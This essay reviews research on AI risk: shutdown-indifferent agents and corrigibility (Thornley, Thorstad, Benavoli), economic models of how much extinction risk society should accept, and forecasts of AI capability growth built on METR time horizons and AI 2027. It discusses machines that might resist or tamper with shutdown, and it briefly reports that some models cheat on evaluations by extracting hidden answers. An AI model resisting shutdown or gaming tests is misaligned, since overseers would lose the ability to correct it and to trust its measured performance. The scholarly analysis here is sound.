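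Incomplete preferences avoid this problem, because an agent can lack a preference between two options and still lack one when an extra report is added to either. This gives Thornley a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences against money-pump arguments. Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they try neither to prolong their lives nor to shorten them. The agents move around a grid collecting coins. Ideally, they choose at random how long the game will last and then collect as many coins as possible in that time.

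Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. Suppose an agent can choose between a short game, where it can collect 1 coin, and a long one, where it can collect 100. An ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 100. An agent that chooses each length with equal probability averages 50.5, yet both agents get the maximum score on the measure that Cullen and colleagues call "Usefulness". They acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. How much the difference matters depends on how often a machine's ordinary work lets it choose how long to keep running.

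### Preferences that depend on the request

Thorstad accepts five of Thornley's assumptions for the sake of argument and focuses on another, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when asked. Likewise, a machine could prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once a human has asked it to. Thornley's model has no step where the human asks, so Thorstad adds one.

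The request could change the machine's behaviour in two ways. If the machine takes the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, it may prefer what happens after shutting down, and Thornley's theorem then implies that it will press the button. The off-switch game uses this reasoning. Alternatively, the machine may care about respecting people's wishes, in which case it sees ignoring a request as bad in itself and the assumption of indifference is false. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a machine to dislike manipulating its button. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the machine were already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore emphatic warnings, which nobody has shown.

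This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Thornley's first theorem as evidence that AI will destroy humanity. It has less force against the theorem as a warning to engineers. Thorstad discusses only shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, where the machine would learn something alarming from the request. If a company wants to shut a machine down to replace it with a cheaper model, the machine would learn nothing terrible about its work from the request, and it would comply only if it had some concern for people's wishes.

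Benavoli and colleagues likewise conclude that the value of shutting down has to depend on what the human has said. They assume that a machine's preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about its tasks, so its utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that such a machine can obey both "shut down" and "stay on", whatever its tasks, only if the shutdown part changes with the instruction. A machine may fail to learn this dependence from examples. If the examples don't record what the human wanted in each case, and most of them favour staying on, the machine will learn to stay on even when someone tells it to shut down.

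Their alternative is to build in a bonus for obeying. If disobedience could gain the machine at most 10 points on a task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but over 100 tasks the gain could reach 1,000. No finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the machine useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so it could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues propose *lexicographic* preferences, which work like alphabetical order. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the quality of its work only to break ties.

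These preferences violate continuity (hence the "non-Archimedean utilities" of the paper's title), so the machine has no single utility function. No money pump targets continuity, so this violation would not make the machine exploitable. But like the person who keeps paying pennies, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work to slightly reduce any chance of mishearing a shutdown command. Benavoli and colleagues recognise the difficulty for rules such as "do not kill", which taken literally would forbid a robot to drive. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. That helps, but the machine could still mishear a clear instruction.

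The word "requires" in their title is also too strong for shutdown. They calculate that a large enough finite bonus works for any machine with a known limit on how many tasks it has and how much it could gain from each. An engineer who can set those limits could build a machine that satisfies all four axioms, has an ordinary utility function, and still stops when told to.

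## How much rests on the utility function assumed for humans?

Economists who model AI risk usually leave out the machine's goals, the subject of the last two sections, and look at the people who have to decide whether to use it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones imagines a society with an AI that makes everyone richer but may also kill everyone, and asks how long the society should keep using it. His answer depends heavily on gamma, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

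### What gamma measures

Jones uses a utility function that is standard in economics:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of $c$, and economists call this case *log utility*. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

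The function has *constant relative risk aversion*, which means people's willingness to gamble a given share of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. Suppose a coin toss will either double or cut someone's consumption for life. With log utility, she would accept the toss if the cut were no more than half. With a gamma of 2, she would accept a cut of up to a third, and with a gamma of 3, up to about a quarter.

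The constant $\bar{u}$ makes no difference to the coin toss, but it matters when one of the outcomes is death, to which Jones gives a utility of 0. He sets it using the value that Americans place on their lives. The usual figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. In the model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

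$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}$$

where $u'(c)$ is the utility of a little extra consumption. Setting $v$ to 6 at today's consumption makes $\bar{u}$ equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for a gamma of 2, and 6.5 for a gamma of 3.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first thought experiment, consumption grows at a rate $g$ while the AI is running, and each year of use carries a risk $\delta$ of extinction. After $T$ years, consumption is $e^{gT}$ and the chance of survival is $e^{-\delta T}$. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Society should choose $T$ to maximise $e^{-\delta T}u(e^{gT})$.

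Running the AI a little longer puts $u(c)$ at risk with probability $\delta$ per year, and raises utility by $g\,c\,u'(c)$ per year. Society should stop when the loss catches up with the gain:

$$\delta\,u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c), \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Suppose growth is 10 per cent and the annual risk is 1 per cent. Society should then run the AI until $v(c)$, the value of a year of life, reaches ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility, $v(c)$ is $6 + \log c$, so $\log c$ has to reach 4. That takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer. The chance of extinction over that period is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33 per cent. With a gamma of 2, $v(c)$ is $7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With a gamma of 3, it takes 2.4 years and the chance of extinction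 is 2 per cent.

Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up", and small changes to them matter a great deal. For example, at an annual risk of 2 per cent, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three values of gamma.

Lowering the annual risk can raise the overall chance of extinction, because it makes running the AI for longer worthwhile. If engineers cut the risk to 0.5 per cent a year, a society with log utility should run the AI for 140 years. Its people would end up more than a million times richer, but the overall chance of extinction would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. With a gamma of 2, the same cut raises the overall chance only from about 4 to 5 per cent.

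### A single gamble

In Jones's second thought experiment, society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, so there is no stopping time. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year forever but carries a one-time chance of killing everybody immediately. Jones calculates the largest chance that society should accept.

With a gamma of 2, utility is $7 - 1/c$. Future years count for 2 per cent less with each year that passes, partly because people are impatient and partly because 1 per cent of them die each year. The value of the future is then

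$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + g}$$

This is 325 with ordinary growth and about 341.7 with the AI. The AI is worth adopting if the chance of surviving it is more than 325/341.7, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. The table gives this and Jones's other results.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
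| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) says the first column falls from 33 per cent to "2% or less" when gamma is 2 or 3. The 2023 figure is within that range for a gamma of 3, but slightly above it for a gamma of 2.

The acceptable risk falls so steeply because utility has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. With a gamma of 2, an average American's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. If consumption stayed at today's level, the future would be worth 300, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 350. Ordinary growth would provide half of that increase without AI. With a gamma of 1 (log utility) or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

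This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. If the AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and with a gamma of 2 the future would be worth about 458. Society should then accept a 29 per cent risk of extinction. In this model, better medicine justifies a much larger risk than infinite wealth does. Anyone who would accept a large risk for AI's benefits therefore has to explain why a less dangerous system couldn't provide the medicine.

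### Can anyone measure gamma?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1, and they treat values up to 2 as reasonable. With a gamma of 1.5, Jones's formula for the single gamble gives an acceptable risk of about 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a gamma of 2. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones (2025) cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. A society that believed those researchers could therefore either accept or reject the gamble with a reasonable gamma.

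More data may not help much, because economists estimate gamma from how people save, work and take risks, where the stakes are modest changes in income. At that scale, the candidate values of gamma imply similar choices. In the coin toss, one person would risk a third of her consumption and another would risk half. Jones's first experiment applies the same curves to people who are 55 times richer. Pindyck had a similar complaint about climate models, whose damage formulas give similar results for mild warming but very different ones for catastrophic warming. Growiec and Prettner add that how people spread their consumption over a lifetime may not reveal how much extinction risk they would accept.

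It also matters whose gamma the model uses. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

### How bad is it to be dead?

Growiec and Prettner find that the immediate extinction risk society should accept depends heavily on gamma. With AI-driven growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the acceptable risk is only about 0.001 per cent for a gamma of 2. Their table gives 0.28 per cent for a gamma of 1.5 (misprinted as 0.0028 in their text) and 45 per cent for log utility. Two models with the same gamma can also disagree greatly.

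Growiec and Prettner's figure for the acceptable risk at a gamma of 2 is thousands of times smaller than Jones's, mainly because they set the zero of utility at a different level of consumption. Jones infers that level from the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner use the minimum consumption on which a person can survive. Their results are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, so if people consume $47,000 a year, they could survive on one dollar a year. People would then already have nearly all the utility they could ever have, and growth could add almost nothing. Raising the minimum to a fiftieth of today's consumption would increase the acceptable risk to about 1 per cent, nearly a thousand times Growiec and Prettner's figure.

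Jones's curves have the opposite problem. With a gamma of 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with a gamma of 3, at about $11,000. Taken literally, the model implies that the several billion people who live on less would be no worse off dead. Log utility avoids this because it reaches zero only at about $100 a year, but it also makes a one-in-three chance of extinction acceptable. It seems unlikely that any curve in this family describes both an American's trade-offs between money and safety and a poor farmer's wish to stay alive.

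### People who are not yet born

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations makes society more careful if AI only makes people richer, but less careful if AI also halves the death rate. With a gamma of 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent in the first case, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent in the second. This happens because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and a patient society puts great weight on the extra people.

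This result depends on adding up everybody's utility, so that a population twice as large is twice as good. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) tries other ways of counting. In one comparison, the AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 per cent if utility rises in proportion to population, 36 per cent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent if it levels off more sharply. The 36 per cent figure is doubtful because it comes from setting today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, which gives today's population the same utility as extinction.

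Jones acknowledges a related objection. His planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. If they are right, all the levels of risk he calculates as acceptable are too high.

### Waiting until it is safer

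In the first thought experiment, the economy stops growing as soon as society switches the AI off. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden (2024) instead assumes that ordinary growth of 2 per cent continues. With almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. In some of his other cases, it becomes best not to use the AI at all.

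Houlden also lets society pause to work on safety before it starts. He originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk quickly and society was either patient or had a low gamma. In August 2025 he announced that an error had made his code select choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, he finds that some pauses are worthwhile. He left the original table in the post, but it is not reliable evidence against pausing because it came from the faulty code.

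The single gamble suggests why a pause can be worthwhile even with a high gamma. With a gamma of 2 and a risk of 4 per cent, adopting the AI now increases the value of the future from 325 to 328. If ten years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting and then adopting the AI increases it to about 330.6, after discounting for the delay. The delay does little harm because utility has a ceiling, so people lose little by getting rich ten years later. Waiting is the better choice as long as the work brings the risk below about 2.9 per cent.

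### Could going faster be safer?

In Jones's model, society faces no risk of extinction if it leaves the AI alone. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think this is the wrong comparison, because dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. Their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) assumes that the risk in any year depends on how advanced technology is. A society that stagnates at a dangerous level therefore faces the same risk every year and eventually suffers a catastrophe. If the danger passes once technology has advanced far enough, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, for example, the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent over 50 years and 22 per cent over 25.

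In a second model, technology always makes the world riskier, but a planner can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, they lose less utility by giving up a given amount of consumption, and they have more to lose by dying. The planner therefore spends more on safety, and the risk can rise at first and then fall. This happens only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, so a high gamma, which made Jones's society wary of AI, is here a reason to expect that growth will eventually make people safer.

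The argument applies to speeding up all technology, but AI companies are speeding up one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In this example, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if technology advances slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem also doesn't cover what they call transition risks, which come from the act of developing something new. Jones's single gamble is one of these. If every experiment carries its own risk, doing the experiments sooner changes only the date of a catastrophe. Rushing can also make each experiment more dangerous. Suppose that the annual risk rises with the square of the pace. Doubling the pace then halves the time but quadruples the annual risk, so the total risk roughly doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth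 increases transition risk in cases like this, in a passage from the 2025 version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an earlier draft, also raised Yudkowsky's worry that work on unsafe AI may be easier to divide among many researchers than work on safe AI, so that extra resources would speed up the unsafe work more.

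Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of the newer version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against assuming that zero growth is safe. It doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, because that depends on how much of AI's danger comes from the transition.

### A decision that hardly depends on gamma

Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI and considers how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. How much society should spend, however, depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1 per cent over ten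 years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of its output each year if people care only about themselves, or 29.5 per cent if they also care about one future generation the size of today's population.

Jones uses a gamma of 2 throughout. Solving his equation with other values, while keeping the value of life at $10 million, gives about 18 per cent for a gamma of 1 and 14 per cent for a gamma of 3. In the single gamble, moving from almost log utility to a gamma of 3 cut the acceptable risk from 35 to 1.9 per cent. Gamma matters much less here because the choice is between slightly less consumption now and a better chance of staying alive. People make such choices when they pay for a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher wages. The value of a statistical life already reflects those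 choices, so the calculation doesn't require a guess about what being 55 times richer would be worth.

The main uncertainty is now whether spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of society's output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, for which he had little evidence. But researchers can at least gather evidence on effectiveness by testing particular safety measures, whereas they cannot observe how much a person would enjoy infinite consumption.

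## How much rests on an assumed rate of capability growth?

Jones assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year and keep it there. People who forecast AI itself have to make a similar assumption about how fast its capability will grow, and their dates for dangerous AI depend heavily on it. Past data don't settle which rate to assume, because curves that nearly match over the last few years can differ greatly over the next ten.

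### Three growth curves

The simplest assumption is a fixed doubling time. If capability starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

This is exponential growth. It passes any finite level eventually but never becomes infinite.

A second assumption is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the first $n$ doublings take

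$$T_0 \cdot \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

This total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ becomes, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 10 months and $\alpha$ is 10 per cent, capability becomes infinite after 100 months. Real capability does not become infinite, so the curve must stop applying before then, and the modeller has to choose when.

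The third assumption is that research has diminishing returns. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

One equation covers all three cases. Let $A$ be capability, and let its rate of increase depend on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{p}$$

The exponent $p$ measures how much past progress helps to produce more. The doubling time stays fixed if $p$ is 1, shrinks if $p$ is above 1, and grows if $p$ is below 1. If $p$ is about 1.15, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The table starts with a capability of 1 and sets $k$ to 1 per year.

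| Exponent $p$ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |

After one year, somebody whose measurements could be off by 10 per cent would be unable to tell these curves apart.

### Machines that improve machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers pointed out that this argument assumes, roughly, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, capability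 grows without limit, but if the improvements are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

Economists have an equation for research that makes the premise more precise. Charles Jones introduced this version in the 1990s:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add, given that some will duplicate each other's work, and $\phi$ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. While people do the research, $L$ grows slowly. But if AI systems do it, and their effective number rises in proportion to their capability, we can replace $L$ with a multiple of $A$. The exponent on $A$ is then $\lambda + \phi$, and an explosion occurs only if that sum is above 1.

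Thorstad doubts that capabilities will grow at the assumed rate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, citing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that sustaining that pace takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

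This is good evidence that $\phi$ is below 1, but an explosion doesn't require $\phi$ to be above 1. Over about four decades, research effort on chips doubled roughly four times, while the number of transistors doubled roughly twenty times. When growth is steady, the ratio of transistor doublings to research doublings equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, which is above 1 exactly when $\lambda+\phi$ is. The ratio for chips is about 5, so if chips could do their own research, the figures behind Thorstad's example would favour an explosion. For the whole American economy, Bloom's figures give a ratio of only about a third. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the ratio for AI software could plausibly be above 1, but nobody has measured it well enough to know whether it is.

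Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of the time on a research project is spent thinking and 10 per cent waiting for experiments. Even if AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project goes only ten times faster. In the equation, $L$ would then stop rising with $A$, and the exponent would fall back to $\phi$. Defenders of the explosion can reply that it needn't last for ever to be dangerous, and that a tenfold acceleration would already be alarming. That reply is fair, but it replaces Good's conclusion with a weaker one about how far AI gets before it meets a bottleneck.

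### From 12 hours to a month

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measurements that many forecasters extrapolate. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours means that the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours.

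METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of 196.5 days for all models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 88.6 days for those since 2024. In February, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away. The table shows how long after the release of Opus 4.6 the horizon would reach a working month and ten working years (20,000 hours). The last two rows start from the shortest doubling time and then change the shape of the curve.

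| Assumption | To one working month | To ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 11 months | 31 months |
| Doubling every 131 days | 16 months | 46 months |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 25 months | 69 months |
| First doubling 89 days, each 10% shorter | 10 months | 20 months |
| First doubling 89 days, each 10% longer | 13 months | 52 months |

The doubling time matters much more than the shape for the nearer target, but changing the shape can add or subtract most of a year or more for the further one.

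All three doubling times are defensible. The slowest uses the longest record and averages over several changes in how developers build models, though its three earliest models were scored on an older set of tasks. The middle one uses the new tasks throughout. The fastest uses the fewest models and covers the period in which developers began to train "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, treats as a possible cause of the acceleration. If that method keeps working, the recent trend is the relevant one. But *METR time horizons*, a forum post that accepts the faster trend, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

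The choice of tasks affects the trend too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks, compared with 131 days on the newer set. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Why the measurements run out

To find a horizon $h$, METR assumes that a system's chance of completing a task of length $t$ follows a particular curve:

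$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system completes 80 per cent of 3-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results.

This works well when there are plenty of tasks that the system usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. METR has about 230 tasks, but none is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those, so the rest are estimates. When a system can do most of the long tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate drops, and the estimate of that length depends on the assumed curve.

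METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's real failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended the estimated horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizon estimates by up to 35 per cent, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.

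The same analysis explains an error that METR corrected in March 2026. A term in its calculation had flattened all the curves slightly, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so at 89 days per doubling it delays every later date by only about a month. The ordinary uncertainty in the estimates is far larger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At the fastest rate, a horizon of one working month is 15 months away if the current horizon is 5 hours and 4 months away if it is 66 hours.

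In May 2026 METR noted on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Some models also cheat, for example by extracting hidden source code that contains the answer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

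METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 62, 36 and 25 hours when Astra came out, about seven months later. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle prediction, but METR changed its tasks in between, and the uncertainty range for the starting estimate, 5 to 66 hours, is wide enough to include all three predictions.

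The trend also remains limited to software tasks, even with the longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the results useful. A forecast of AI that runs its own research needs a separate assumption about this kind of judgement, because extending the curve for software tasks doesn't provide one.

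### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. It became famous partly because it came with a quantitative forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. None of its authors gave 2027 as their median date for superintelligence, but they argued that it was plausible.

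The simpler of their two models extends METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times in five. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and the coder arrives soon after the horizon reaches a threshold. Each forecaster put about 40 per cent probability on a fixed doubling time and about 40 per cent on each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. The model then adds further acceleration, on the assumption that better AI speeds up AI research.

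In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) examined the code and objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. Someone else started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got a median arrival date of 2035.

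Shrinking doubling times also make one disagreement between the forecasters less important. Nikola Jurkovic thought that a horizon of a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Eli Lifland required ten years, which is 80 times longer. If we leave out the extra acceleration and count 167 working hours to a month, a fixed doubling time puts these thresholds 45 and 73 months from the start, a gap of 28 months. If each doubling is shorter than the last, they are 29 and 37 months away, and the gap is only eight months.

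The forecasters originally treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, despite its importance. At 10 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. At 5 per cent, it takes 90 months, and at 15 per cent, the figure in the caption of a graph they published, it takes 30.

One of their reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last was that a person who can do a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month task, whereas going from one day to two may require more. This is somewhat plausible, since an engineer who can manage a long project can usually manage a longer one. But the model depends on a more exact claim, that going from one month to two takes about a third less time than going from one day to two. titotal doubts even the general claim for language models, because they learn from examples, and far fewer examples exist of long projects than of short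 ones.

titotal also ran the research acceleration backwards. The equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that such help had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. He had entered a figure from within that range for the present, but the equation had also slowed down the past.

In the critique, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, both with three adjustable numbers and both growing faster than exponentially. They fit about equally well, but one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. METR prefers an ordinary exponential, which fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or the particular hyperbola it tried. Titotal thinks 11 data points are too few to justify fitting anything more complicated.

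### What the authors changed

Lifland read the critique before publication. He agreed to drop one of the arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last, and agreed that a widely shared graph labelled as AI 2027's prediction did not represent the model's output. He had already released a version that treated how fast doubling times shrink as uncertain. He and his colleagues still thought theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it let other people see and criticise their reasoning.

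In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees much of the dispute as being about how closely a model should match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes demands too much. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of such models, but its author had set the probability that each capability doubling takes less time than the last to about zero when trying out the code.

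Publishing the code had the benefit Lifland claimed, because it let readers discover that the starting horizon hardly mattered, which they could not have learned from the story alone. That is a reason to publish models, but not to believe their dates. In December 2025 the team released the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. The team attributed most of the delay to assuming that AI would speed up AI progress less before coding was fully automated. New data about AI accounted for less of it.

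### Has the feedback started?

The best evidence on the assumed rate of capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks inside the company, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from using AI in research.

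Both figures are uncertain. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's concern that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

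If both estimates are right, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. If AI has given research a single boost, each further two years' worth will also take a year. But if every such advance doubles the speed again, the next will take six months, the one after that three months, and infinitely many will fit into the following year. One measured doubling of speed is compatible with both scenarios, so to distinguish them, forecasters need to know whether the speed keeps rising as the models improve.

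METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Its other evidence suggests that people still did much of the work, with AI mostly assisting them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation at another company. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code to serve models. The bottleneck objection predicts this kind of unevenness, although the weak areas may improve too.

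### Scoring the forecast

The AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. At that pace, events that the story fits into two years would take about three. Other assessments differ widely. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is falling further behind that timeline.

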